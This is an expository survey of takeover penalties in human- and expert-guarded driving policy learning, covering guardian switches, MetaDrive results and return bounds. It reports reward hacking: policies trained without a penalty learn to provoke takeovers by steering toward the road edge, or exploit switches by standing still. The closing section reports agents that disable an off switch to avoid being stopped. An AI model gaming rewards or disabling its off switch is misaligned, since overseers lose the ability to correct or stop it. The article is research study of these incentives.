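# Takeover penalties in human-guided and expert-guarded driving policy learning

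## What a takeover penalty is

A takeover penalty is a training signal that counts against a driving policy when someone or something else has to take control of the vehicle. The policy is a learned function, usually a neural network, that maps what the vehicle observes to steering, throttle and brake. It makes mistakes while it learns, and driving mistakes can be dangerous, so researchers often use a guardian, which can be a person, an already trained expert policy or a set of rules, to step in when the policy drives badly. A takeover is the period when the guardian's actions replace the policy's.

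*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) models training on a driving lesson, in which the student drives and the instructor can take the controls. The student learns partly by watching the instructor get the car out of trouble and partly by driving freely in between. But if being rescued has no consequences for the student, they may finish every lesson unharmed and still be unable to drive alone. A driving policy can even learn to provoke takeovers by its guardian, because the guardian drives well and the policy collects the reward. A takeover penalty discourages the policy from relying on rescue. It may be a negative reward, a separate cost that training tries to keep low, or a low value that the algorithm assigns to the action the guardian rejected.

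### One training step

At each small time step in training, the policy receives a state $s$, which consists of the current sensor readings and route information, and proposes an action $a_n$ ($n$ for "novice"). In MetaDrive, the simulator used in most experiments with takeover penalties, an action is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1. According to the *Action and Policy* page of MetaDrive's documentation, the first number scales the maximum steering angle, and the second scales engine force when it is positive and braking force when it is negative. The pair (0.4, 0.4) makes the car turn left under moderate throttle.

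Next comes the switch, the rule or judgement that decides whether the guardian takes over. Write $I(s,a_n)=1$ if it does and 0 if it does not, and write $a_h$ for the guardian's action. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, express the action that the car actually performs as

$$\hat a = I(s,a_n)\,a_h + (1-I(s,a_n))\,a_n .$$

The car moves, producing a new state $s'$. The algorithm then records the step in a replay buffer, from which it later draws batches of past steps to update the policy. Each record holds the state, the policy's proposed action, whether a takeover happened, the guardian's action if there was one, and the next state. When the guardian replaces the policy's action, the buffer therefore still keeps the overruled action, even though the car never performed it.

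Neither driver alone produces the resulting journey. A mixed policy does:

$$\pi_b(a\mid s)=G(s)\,\pi_h(a\mid s)+\big(1-I(s,a)\big)\,\pi_n(a\mid s),\qquad G(s)=\Pr_{a'\sim\pi_n(\cdot\mid s)}\big[I(s,a')=1\big].$$

Here $\pi_n$ is the policy, $\pi_h$ is the guardian, and $G(s)$ is the probability that the policy proposes an action the guardian rejects. The car takes an action either because the policy proposes it and the guardian accepts it, or because the guardian rejects the policy's proposal and chooses that action instead. If the guardian would reject 30% of the policy's proposals at some junction, then $G=0.3$ there, and the guardian does 30% of the driving through it. The training data all come from $\pi_b$, but $\pi_n$ must eventually drive alone.

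### The reinforcement learning underneath

Most of these methods build on reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from a numerical reward $r$ that follows each action. The policy's goal is a high return, the sum of present and future rewards:

$$g_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 90% at $\gamma=0.99$.

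The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Nobody knows these values in advance, so the algorithm estimates them by temporal-difference learning. It compares its estimate for one step with the reward it received plus its own estimate for the next step, and shrinks the difference:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a).$$

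Suppose a takeover gives a reward of −1, all other rewards are zero, and $\gamma=0.9$. The Q-value of the step with the takeover settles at −1. Repeated updates then bring the Q-value of the step before it to −0.9 and that of the step before that to −0.81. The penalty can therefore lower the Q-value of an earlier mistake, such as a careless lane change that made the takeover necessary.

Actor-critic methods train two networks together. The critic estimates Q-values, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimated Q-values. Many of these methods can use the guardian's driving because they are "off-policy", meaning that they can learn from steps another driver produced.

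### Why the charge is hard to place

Ordinary reinforcement learning assigns a reward to the action the car performed, since that action led to the next state. During a takeover, the car performs the guardian's action, which is probably a good one. The action at fault is the one the guardian overruled, but the car never performed it, so it did not lead to a next state.

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with the most obvious scheme, a reward of +1 for human actions and −1 for overruled ones. Temporal-difference learning needs the state that followed an action, but an overruled action is never performed, so the algorithm can't compute the −1 update. Observing that state would require letting the car perform the rejected action, which the guardian is there to prevent.

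One way round this is to treat the guardian as part of the world. The record then pairs the policy's proposal with whatever came next, regardless of who caused it, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analysed this arrangement for safety filters that move an unsafe action to the nearest safe one. It found that information is lost because many different unsafe proposals end up as the same executed action and so earn the same reward, an effect it calls action aliasing. A guardian that drives as it sees fit should lose even more information, because its action need not depend on the proposal at all. Once the guardian has overruled them, a slight drift and a swerve into oncoming traffic look identical, and without a penalty both can look as good as competent driving.

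Adding a penalty restores some of the difference. Markgraf and colleagues describe this as the common remedy, with the penalty often proportional to how far the safeguard had to move the action. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) found that a penalty at every intervention improved training in experiments with an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor. Such safeguards stay on after training, so these results provide little evidence about a policy that has to act without one.

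Human guardians also create a timing problem because they react late. Li and colleagues point out that by the time a person takes the wheel, the policy may already be proposing the correct manoeuvre, in which case a naive penalty punishes the recovery instead of the error.

### Origins, 2017–2018

Of three projects from these two years, one penalized the policy for a takeover, one ended the drive at a takeover, and one let the policy learn from a takeover without a penalty.

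In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn Atari games for about four and a half hours, replacing any "catastrophic" action with a safe one and the reward for that step with a penalty. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over permanently. The agent caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. The researchers chose only catastrophes that a last-moment correction could prevent. Losing a point in Pong did not qualify, because the decisive error often came hundreds of frames earlier.

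Their comparison agent kept receiving large penalties after the initial period of human blocking ended, but it never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. Even the protected Pong agent went on attempting the forbidden move about once in a hundred games. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting, which can happen when an agent errs so rarely that it is seldom penalized. The attempts stopped when they froze learning and removed the randomness from the agent's choices.

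In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used reinforcement learning to train a real car, a two-seat Renault Twizy with one forward-facing camera, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The reward was forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver intervened. The design has no explicit penalty, but ending the episode works as one because the policy loses all the reward it would still have earned. With their discount factor of 0.9 and a steady speed, that loss equals roughly ten steps of reward. The better of their two versions, which first compressed the camera images, drove the whole route without a takeover after 11 training episodes and 15 minutes of driving. By comparison, holding the wheel straight at constant speed resulted in 22.7 metres per takeover.

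Kendall and colleagues noted that the training signal weakens as the policy improves and takeovers become rare. Saunders and colleagues quantified the same difficulty in Pong. Their classifier needed about 120 examples of catastrophes, which took about four hours to collect from an unskilled agent early in training. Collecting them from an agent that already avoided most catastrophes would have taken 110 days.

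*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) has no takeover penalty. It improves on DAgger, an earlier imitation algorithm that uses a weighted coin toss at each step to decide whether the expert or the learner drives. Human experts struggle with this because the car doesn't respond reliably to their inputs. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the person takes control when the car enters a dangerous situation and keeps it until the car is safe again. The policy then learns to copy what the person did during those recoveries, and the algorithm discards the overruled actions. In a test on a real car with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions or road departures, while DAgger had one of each, but Kelly and colleagues warn that the test was too small to carry much statistical weight.

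Current robotics still uses all of these ideas. *UniIntervene++* (2026) lists RLIF and HIL-SERL among its predecessors. RLIF gives a negative reward when a takeover begins. HIL-SERL stores human corrections with both the demonstrations and the robot's own experience. *UniIntervene++* itself contributes a second learning agent that decides when takeovers happen.

### Two meanings of "less reliance"

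A claim that a method reduces reliance on the guardian can mean either that takeovers became rarer during training or that the policy drives better in a test without the guardian. The usual measure of takeovers is the takeover rate, the share of training steps in which the guardian is in control. This rate matters to whoever pays for the human's time, while people who later ride in the car depend on how well the policy drives unaided.

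The two often move together, but they don't have to. A car that barely moves needs few takeovers, and a tired or lenient guardian steps in less often whatever the policy does. Takeovers can also fall without a penalty. In the last round of HG-DAgger's training, Kelly and colleagues collected fewer human corrections than planned because the policy had learned to stay out of danger. A falling takeover rate is therefore weak evidence that a penalty had any effect.

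Peng and colleagues report a case in which takeover rate is a poor guide to unaided performance. They trained a policy with their full method and again without temporal-difference learning. The human controlled 37% of the training steps in the full version and 34% in the reduced one, so the reduced version looks marginally better by takeover rate. In unaided tests, however, the full version reached its destination 86% of the time and the reduced version 22%. The reduced version's figures have no error range, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

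### MetaDrive and its measures

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) is a simulator built to test whether driving skill carries over to unfamiliar roads. It assembles maps from standard pieces such as straights, curves, ramps, forks, roundabouts and intersections, adding one at a time at random and backtracking when a new piece would cross the existing road. Rule-based traffic fills the map, and the safety experiments also scatter cones and broken-down vehicles across it. By default, the policy receives 240 distance readings in a ring around the car, with a range of 50 metres, but no camera image. It also receives the car's speed, heading and position in the lane, and the direction of the next checkpoints on its route. A person can take control by keyboard, gamepad or steering wheel, and the simulator includes a trained expert policy, so both human and machine guardians are easy to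 set up.

Three numbers recur in the experiments:

- **Success rate** is the share of episodes in which the car reaches its destination.
- **Safety cost** adds 1 for each collision with a vehicle or an obstacle. It is unrelated to the takeover penalty, and some methods never show it to the policy.
- **Return** is the total reward over an episode. In the original design, the reward at each step is the distance gained along the lane plus a small bonus for speed, with +10 at the end for arriving or −5 for crashing or leaving the road. The guardian experiments of 2021 and 2022 raised the arrival bonus to +20.

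Li and colleagues recommend success rate for comparisons across maps, because longer roads yield more return regardless of how well the car drives. In the human demonstrations that Li, Peng and Zhou recorded, the car reached its destination in 98% of episodes, with an average safety cost of 0.16.

Experimenters test policies on different roads from those used in training. The expert-guided experiments of Peng and colleagues used 100 scenes for training and 50 for testing, while the human-guided ones of Li and colleagues used 50 of each, and both groups removed the guardian for the test. This test is demanding, but it changes the roads and removes the guardian at the same time. Li and colleagues showed that a policy trained on a single map does far worse on new maps even when no guardian was involved, and that the gap closes as the number of training maps grows. A poor score in an unaided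 test can therefore reflect dependence on the guardian, unfamiliar roads, or both. Separating these causes would require another run on the same test roads with the guardian present. Good scores on generated maps also do not necessarily carry over to real ones. When the simulator's developers tested their policies on traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving company Waymo, training on more generated maps brought no improvement.

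## How the guardian decides when to take over

A takeover penalty trains the policy to avoid whatever triggers a takeover, which is not always bad driving. For example, the policy learns to stay away from other cars if the switch responds to the distance from them, and to agree with an expert if the switch responds to disagreement with that expert. One way to judge a switch is to work out how a policy would drive if it were trained only to avoid takeovers, with no reward for making progress.

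### Comparing actions

In the expert-guided method of Peng and colleagues, the guardian is a trained expert policy that assigns a probability to every possible action. The expert takes over when the probability of the policy's proposal falls below a threshold $\eta$:

$$I(s,a_n)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \pi_h(a_n\mid s)<\eta .$$

Steering and throttle are continuous, so this quantity is a probability density, and the deviation it allows depends on how spread out the expert's distribution is. For example, if we consider only steering, with a normal distribution and a threshold of 0.05, an expert with a standard deviation of 0.3 accepts steering up to 0.77 from its mean. An expert with a standard deviation of 0.1 accepts only up to 0.30, although the two may drive equally well. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) found that the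 expert-guided method did very poorly with one of their experts. They attribute this to that expert's less random actions, which made the switch reject more of the policy's proposed actions.

Peng and colleagues prove a bound on the danger during training. Suppose the expert's action leads to an unsafe state with probability at most $p$ at every step. Let $\hat V$ be the expected number of unsafe steps under the mixed policy, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$. Then

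$$\hat V\le\frac{p}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\right),$$

where $K_\eta$ is the largest area of the action space that the switch accepts in any state. The 1 in the brackets is the risk of the expert driving alone. The $1/\eta$ covers dangerous actions that slip past the switch. Every accepted action has a density of at least $\eta$ under the expert, so if dangerous actions filled more than $p/\eta$ of the accepted region, the expert itself would fail more often than $p$. The last term covers accepted actions that do no immediate harm but lead somewhere risky even for the expert.

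A higher threshold shrinks the last two terms, so a stricter guardian lowers the upper bound on training risk. But the bound is loose. With $p=0.001$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.05$ and an accepted area of 1 (a quarter of MetaDrive's action square), it permits 12 discounted failures, compared with 0.1 for the expert alone. One step of the proof also replaces the policy's probability with 1, which is valid for a finite list of actions. Continuous steering needs an extra assumption because a probability density can exceed 1. The theorem covers only the mixed policy, so it gives no guarantee for the learned policy driving without the guardian.

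Peng and colleagues varied the threshold $\eta$ and found that performance fell as the guardian became stricter, with $\eta$ above 0.05. They attributed this to the policy having less freedom to explore. At $\eta=1$ the expert drove throughout. Their method automatically raises the weight on the takeover cost while takeovers exceed a set limit, so the weight grew until it damaged training. At $\eta=0$ the guardian never takes over, and the method reduces to soft actor-critic, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm it builds on.

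The quality of the expert also matters, because the switch uses the expert's habits as the standard of good driving. The main expert reached its destination in 86% of test episodes. When Peng and colleagues replaced it with earlier versions that had success rates of 60% and 30%, the car had more collisions during training and the final policy had a lower return. They suspect that an immature expert intervenes chaotically, which would make the penalty close to noise.

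Under this switch, a policy trained only to avoid takeovers would imitate the expert, including its faults. It couldn't avoid takeovers by parking, because a competent expert gives a low probability to braking on an open road. Peng and colleagues tested something close to this when they set the driving reward to zero. The resulting policy still succeeded in 79% of unaided tests, compared with 85% for the full method. Avoiding takeovers may not fully explain this result, because the method also has a term that directly raises the Q-values of the expert's actions.

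### Distance rules

A simpler guardian could take over whenever the car comes too near another vehicle or the edge of the road. When Peng and colleagues replaced the probability threshold with such a rule, the unaided success rate fell from 0.85 to 0.57, and the average safety cost per test episode rose from 0.56 to 0.91. They attribute this to the impossibility of writing rules for every dangerous situation.

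A second reason is probably that a distance rule responds to where the car is, regardless of what the policy proposes to do next. A policy that steers correctly past a row of cones gets the same penalty as one that steers into them, if both come equally close. A policy can avoid takeovers just by keeping its distance, for example by standing still in an empty lane. However, the experiment compared only one hand-written rule with one tuned alternative, so it is weak evidence against rules in general.

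Researchers still use rules, often together with a comparison of the expert's and the policy's actions. In *TakeAD* (2025), a rule-based expert takes over for a fixed two seconds if it detects a likely collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) examines the timing of such triggers in end-to-end driving, where one network maps sensor data to a driving plan. A trigger that extrapolates the car's present speed can fire too early because it ignores that the car could brake, and the policy then experiences few of the dangerous situations its own mistakes lead to. A late trigger may leave no room to recover. The researchers replayed the expert's plans from states before a takeover and found that they did not always prevent the crash. Their replacement trigger accounts for whether a crash is still avoidable.

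### Comparing expected outcomes

Both kinds of switch can penalize good but unusual driving. Xue and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The policy proposes to overtake, but the cautious guardian would keep following. Because the two actions differ, an action-based switch hands control to the guardian every time, and the car never overtakes.

Their method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), compares expected returns instead. The guardian takes over when

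$$V^{\pi_h}(s)-\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_n(\cdot\mid s)}\,Q^{\pi_h}(s,a)>\varepsilon .$$

The first term is the expected return if the guardian drives from here on. The second is the expected return if the policy chooses the next action and the guardian drives after that. Suppose following the slow vehicle is worth 50 and the threshold is 1.2, as in the experiments. If pulling out into a clear lane is worth 51, the policy keeps control. It also keeps control at 49, since a loss of 1 is below the threshold. If another car is approaching fast in that lane and pulling out is worth 40, the loss is 10 and the guardian takes over.

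Xue and colleagues derive a bound on the mixed policy's return $J(\pi_b)$ for each kind of switch. Their action-based version triggers when the policy gives the guardian's actions an average log-probability below a threshold $\ell$. For that switch,

$$J(\pi_h)+B\;\ge\; J(\pi_b)\;\ge\; J(\pi_h)-B,\qquad B=\frac{\sqrt2\,(1-\beta)R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{H-\ell}.$$

(The printed theorem has the guardian's return in the middle, but the proof makes clear that the mixed policy's belongs there.) $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, and $\beta$ is the share of takeovers, weighted by how much the two drivers differ. $H$ has to be the guardian's average log-probability for its own actions for the proof to work; the paper calls it the entropy, which normally has the opposite sign. For the value-based switch there is only a lower bound:

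$$J(\pi_b)\ge J(\pi_h)-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

There is no upper bound, which Xue and colleagues want because it lets the mixed policy outperform a mediocre guardian. The lower bound is also tighter, with one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ instead of two. At $\gamma=0.99$, that is a factor of 100 instead of 10,000.

In practice, neither bound restricts the mixed policy's return much. With $\varepsilon=1.2$ and $\beta=0.05$, the second bound allows the mixed policy to fall 114 points short of the guardian. If each step earns about one point, an endless drive has a discounted return of only 100, so the bound would permit a mixed policy that earned nothing. The upper bound for the action-based switch is usually thousands of points above anything a car could earn, so it can't be what limits the policy's return.

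The experiments are the stronger evidence for the value-based switch. TS2C learned within 200,000 steps from guardians of high, medium and low quality, while the two weaker guardians clearly limited the expert-guided method. When Xue and colleagues changed only TS2C's switch, making it action-based, the method performed badly, which suggests that the switch was the cause. In a MetaDrive scene like their example, the car stayed behind the slow vehicle under the action-based switch and overtook it under the value-based one.

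To gain these advantages, TS2C needs a reward function to estimate returns from, and it must first collect 50,000 steps of the guardian's own driving, with random noise added, to train ten value networks. The guardian also takes over when the variance of the ten networks' estimates exceeds 2.5, a sign that the car is somewhere unfamiliar. Xue and colleagues chose the thresholds to keep takeovers below 5% of steps, and report that changing them made little difference.

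A policy trained only to avoid takeovers could exploit this switch by standing still. If a stationary car stays put for one more step, the guardian could still set off from the same place a step later, so the loss is about $(1-\gamma)V$, or 1% of the value of the drive. For any drive worth less than 100 points, that loss is below the threshold of 1.2, so the switch would let the car stand still indefinitely. In TS2C itself, the driving reward discourages this, and takeovers add only a small fixed penalty.

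### A person's judgement

In human-AI copilot optimization, Li and colleagues replaced the formula with a person who watches the car and takes over by turning the wheel or pressing a paddle, either to prevent an accident or to end useless behaviour such as getting stuck. The person would soon take over if the car stayed parked, but would probably allow a sensible overtake. Peng and colleagues also replaced their expert with a person in an early trial on a single map. The policy reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, while soft actor-critic with a safety constraint needed 185,000 steps for a similar result.

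A person's threshold is invisible, however, and it moves. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model it as a limit on accumulated error. The person takes over at time $t$ if

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t}c^*(s_i,a_i)>\alpha ,$$

where $c^*$ is the person's private sense of how bad each action was and $w$ is how far back they look. An attentive supervisor has a low $\alpha$. A distracted one has a high $\alpha$ and reacts only to serious errors, although a single error large enough to exceed the limit triggers a takeover at once. Zhu and colleagues expect $\alpha$ to rise as the policy improves, because people begin to trust it to correct itself.

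In the study by Zhu and colleagues, human supervisors sometimes took over late without being asked to. They failed to react in time, waited to see whether the car would recover, or took control too late to prevent a crash. The supervisors afterwards graded each takeover on a four-point scale. A 1 meant a minor mistake, a 2 meant a crash within ten steps unless someone intervened, a 3 meant an immediate emergency, and a 4 meant the car had already crashed or could no longer be saved.

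Late corrections show a policy how to escape a crash but not how to avoid drifting towards one. To measure the effect of delay, the researchers used a simulated humanoid robot and a computed expert whose reaction time they could control. They trained HG-DAgger, which has no takeover penalty, on the same amount of data for each delay. Its reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with average ones and 3,343 with long ones.

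A supervisor's delay can do more harm when the policy is penalized for takeovers. On a simulated highway with human supervisors, HG-DAgger, which has no such penalty, crashed or left the road in 85% of episodes. An older method, which learns a penalty from the moments before each takeover and assumes supervisors react promptly, did so in every episode. Zhu and colleagues' method, which uses the delay grades, did so in 34%. On a roundabout, though, the older method had fewer of these failures than HG-DAgger, so a badly timed penalty isn't always worse than no penalty.

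One remedy is to give the supervisor more warning. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the supervisor sees a forecast of the car's path and uses it to decide whether to take over.

A policy trained only to avoid human takeovers would learn not to alarm its supervisor, which is close to good driving when the supervisor is alert and skilled. Under an inattentive supervisor, small errors that stay below $\alpha$ go unpenalized, while under a nervous one the policy would learn to stay well clear of anything that looks dangerous. If several people share the job, the limit changes depending on who is on duty.

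### Learned gates

Watching continuously is tiring, so recent work trains a network to decide when to call the person in. An earlier approach trains several copies of the policy and calls for help when they disagree. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, show how this earlier approach can fail. In one MetaDrive drive, the copies agreed even though the car in front had turned suddenly and a takeover was necessary. Elsewhere they disagreed on a curve that the policy could already handle.

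The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) learns from the expert's takeovers. The expert supervises the first two drives as usual. A network then learns to assign −1 to each of the expert's actions and +1 to the policy's action in the same state if the two differ by more than a tolerance. Temporal-difference learning spreads these values to earlier steps, so AIM can trigger a takeover before the policy makes a mistake. A takeover begins when the value of the policy's proposed action is higher than 95% of the values for states the policy has already driven through, and ends when the policy's and expert's actions are close again.

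Cai and colleagues argue that calls become rarer as the policy improves because the values fall. But the threshold is a percentile of those values, so it falls with them, and about 5% of the recorded states will always lie above it. Calls can become rarer only if the policy meets its worst situations less often than before. The total time under expert control can also shrink if each takeover gets shorter.

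In unaided tests AIM reached 82% success, against 62% for proxy value propagation and 61% for HG-DAgger, each with 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. The other two methods require that attention even when the expert is only watching, so they trained on 2,000 steps of driving in total, while AIM trained on 7,700. AIM's success fell to 57% without temporal-difference learning, which it uses to look ahead. The expert was a trained policy, not a person, and in the supervised drives it intervened whenever its action and the learner's differed by too much. AIM assumes this same rule, so the result doesn't show whether the gate can learn a person's less consistent judgement. AIM also has no takeover penalty, because its policy imitates the expert. If a penalty were added, the policy would again minimise it by matching the expert's actions.

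Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, doubt that human takeovers are worth imitating. A gate trained on them requested a takeover when the car was safe, apparently because its supervisors had been overcautious near hazards. In their method, AGSA, the gate decides when people take over, and people then rate whether the takeover was warranted and whether their latest stretch of driving went better than the one before. The gate learns the long-term value of requesting a takeover and of not requesting one, and chooses the option with the higher value. The policy receives −1 on the step before a takeover and 0 otherwise, and it never trains on the human driving, which may be poor.

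AGSA also has a return bound, under which the mixed policy's return should be at least that of the better of the two drivers minus $2\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the reward that the method infers from people's preferences. At $\gamma=0.99$ the subtracted term is 20,000 times $\varepsilon_r$, so the bound is useful only if the reward model is almost perfect.

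Xue and colleagues tested AGSA in MetaDrive with students who had little or no experience of the simulator, and made the task harder with random control delays and speed changes. After 20,000 steps, AGSA succeeded in 40% of unaided tests, compared with 19% for RLIF, which penalizes human-initiated takeovers, and 17% for proxy value propagation. The developers of proxy value propagation had obtained 86%, although the conditions differed in several ways besides the participants. AGSA needed human involvement in 40% of steps, while the other two methods needed someone watching throughout. Its safety cost per test drive was higher than RLIF's (5.8 against 3.9), perhaps because its cars got further.

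AGSA's gate depends only on the state, not on the action the policy proposes. Like a distance rule, it therefore teaches the policy to avoid certain situations, in this case the ones people thought deserved help. These include unexplored places as well as dangerous ones, so a policy trained only to avoid takeovers might never go anywhere new.

In *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), performance dropped when human control was limited to 1,500 frames, possibly because the learned gate had too few examples to predict takeovers. *TimelyDAgger* (2026), on robot control, adjusts its learned gate's threshold after each takeover. It lowers the threshold if help came too late, meaning the expert's first movements undid what the robot was doing, and raises it if help came too early, meaning the policy would have done much the same as the expert.

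The self-aware guided exploration of Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, relies on predicted danger. Several networks forecast the next state and the chance of a safety violation, and the method combines them into a number it calls fear:

$$F_t=w\,\hat c_t+(1-w)\,\hat\sigma_t ,$$

where $\hat c_t$ is the predicted chance of a violation and $\hat\sigma_t$ is the uncertainty of the forecast. The expert takes over when $F_t$ exceeds a threshold, which drops when recent forecasts have been wrong. Suppose fear is 0.3 and the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.5. On a familiar road the threshold is near 0.5 and the policy carries on. On a strange one it approaches 0.2 and the expert steps in.

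The penalty here applies to fear itself, with a weight that rises while average fear is above a target, so the policy is penalized for a risky situation even if no takeover follows. It can reduce the penalty by driving more safely or by staying where the forecasts are less uncertain. The uncertainty term is the average spread that the networks predict, which can stay high in busy traffic however much data they are trained on. A policy trained only to minimize fear would therefore have a reason to avoid busy roads. Hu and colleagues do not report anything that extreme. On 100 test scenes built from Waymo recordings and made deliberately dangerous, the collision rate was 13%, against 44% for soft actor-critic, and average speed was only about 5% lower. They warn that bad sensor data or very unusual scenes can distort the fear signal, so the expert may take over too late or unnecessarily.

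## Why policies without a penalty provoke takeovers

A competent guardian drives better than a policy that is still learning, so the car tends to collect more reward after a takeover than it would have without one. Temporal-difference learning can carry this reward back to a swerve that caused the takeover. If the swerve isn't penalized, it can end up with a higher value than ordinary driving, and the policy learns to swerve.

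An invented example shows how large a penalty has to be to prevent this. Suppose a policy that drives as well as it can earns 60 points per episode and needs the guardian for 5 steps. If it swerves instead, the guardian drives for 40 steps and the episode earns 90. Without a penalty, swerving wins by 30 points. With a cost $c$ for each takeover step, driving wins once

$$60-5c>90-40c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c>\tfrac{30}{35}\approx 0.86 .$$

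At $c=0.5$ the swerve still wins, by 70 to 57.5. At $c=1$ driving wins, by 55 to 50.

The break-even cost depends on the gap between the two drivers. An unskilled policy might earn only 20 by itself and still need the guardian for 20 steps. The cost would then have to exceed 3.5 per step to discourage provoked takeovers. If the policy later earns 80 with 5 takeover steps, a cost of 0.29 per step is enough. The incentive to provoke takeovers is therefore strongest early in training, when the policy earns the least by itself.

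A policy also gains less from provoking takeovers when its guardian is clumsy. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people correcting simulated robot arms, and 30% of the takeovers left the task further from completion. But guardians in driving experiments are usually much better than the policies they supervise.

### Training without the penalty

Peng and colleagues removed only the takeover penalty from their expert-guided method. Takeovers became extremely frequent, and the policy learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. In unaided tests it never reached its destination, while the full method did so in 85% of episodes. Its average return was 38 instead of 388, so it left the road after roughly a tenth of the distance the full method covered. Removing the driving reward but keeping the penalty lowered the success rate by only six percentage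 points.

Li and colleagues found that removing the takeover penalty from the human copilot method lowered its success rate from 0.83 to 0.00 and its return from 349 to 85. The car again headed for the boundary. They ran this version only once, with one person supervising. The expert-guided result is more reliable, because Peng and colleagues trained five times and the return varied by only about 4 points.

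Both groups conclude that the policy had learned to exploit its guardian. The policy may instead never have learned to avoid the edge of the road, because the guardian always stepped in before anything bad happened. Scores from unaided tests can't show which explanation is right, since either policy would drive off the road. But the five expert-guided runs all ended the same way, which suggests exploitation, because a policy that had merely failed to learn would probably fail differently from run to run.

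### A reward for human control

The reward can also directly create the incentive to provoke takeovers. The obvious scheme assigns +1 to human actions and −1 to overruled ones. In a preliminary experiment for proxy value propagation, Peng and colleagues used only the +1. The policy learned nothing useful, however much help people gave it. It earned the +1 by misbehaving constantly, so that the human always stayed in control.

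Under this reward, the policy maximizes its return by misbehaving. With $\gamma=0.99$, permanent human control has a discounted return of 100, while a flawless drive without a takeover has a return of 0. More training would only have made the policy better at provoking takeovers. Proxy value propagation itself avoids this kind of reward and assigns its +1 and −1 directly to Q-values.

### How learning algorithms respond to replaced actions

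Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyse the problem in general. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, consists of states $\mathcal S$, actions $\mathcal A$, transition probabilities $P_S$, rewards $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. It assumes that the agent performs whatever action its policy chooses. A modified-action Markov decision process adds one component:

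$$\widetilde{\mathcal M}=(\mathcal S,\mathcal A,P_S,P_A,R,\gamma),$$

where $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ is the probability that the agent actually performs action $a$ in state $s$ if its policy is $\pi$. With a guardian in the car, $P_A$ is the mixed policy. The definition also covers damaged motors, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting it act.

A policy can respond to such replacement in two ways. It can move towards states where replacement benefits it more, for example by driving to the edge of the road so that the guardian will take over there. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. It can also choose its present action, or arrange its own structure, to influence what happens to that action immediately, for example by proposing an absurd steering angle in the middle of the lane to get an immediate takeover. They call this an adversarial policy incentive.

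Whether an algorithm produces either incentive depends on how it values the next step. Assume that the algorithm records the action the car performed, together with the reward and next state that followed. Q-learning then updates its estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

This formula does not include $P_A$, so its solution is the best policy for a world in which nobody replaces actions. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action $a'$, which can be chosen in two ways. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the policy would choose in $s'$, even if the guardian overrules it, so it ignores replacement, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the car actually performs in $s'$. The guardian's future driving therefore affects the value of the current action, which creates the state incentive but not the policy incentive.

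Unlike all three, evolution strategies don't estimate step-by-step values. They try variations of a policy and keep those with the highest total reward. Any reward that a guardian helped to earn counts toward the policy's total, so both incentives are present.

In the invented example, suppose that at the edge of the road the policy would continue into a ditch, worth 0, while the guardian would steer back and complete a drive worth 90. Without discounting, empirical Sarsa values the edge at 90, more than the 60 the policy gets by driving, so it favours going to the edge. Virtual Sarsa values the edge at 0. Q-learning values it at 90 because steering back is the best action available, but this assumes that the policy does the steering. A policy that can drive that well from the edge can drive at least as well from the middle of the lane, so it gains nothing by going to the edge.

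Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in small artificial worlds. In the Off-Switch world, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In Whisky-Gold, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions often replace its own.

| Algorithm | How it values the next step | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
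|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | best available action | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | action the policy would choose | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | action actually performed | yes | no |
| Evolution strategies | no step values, only total reward | yes | no |

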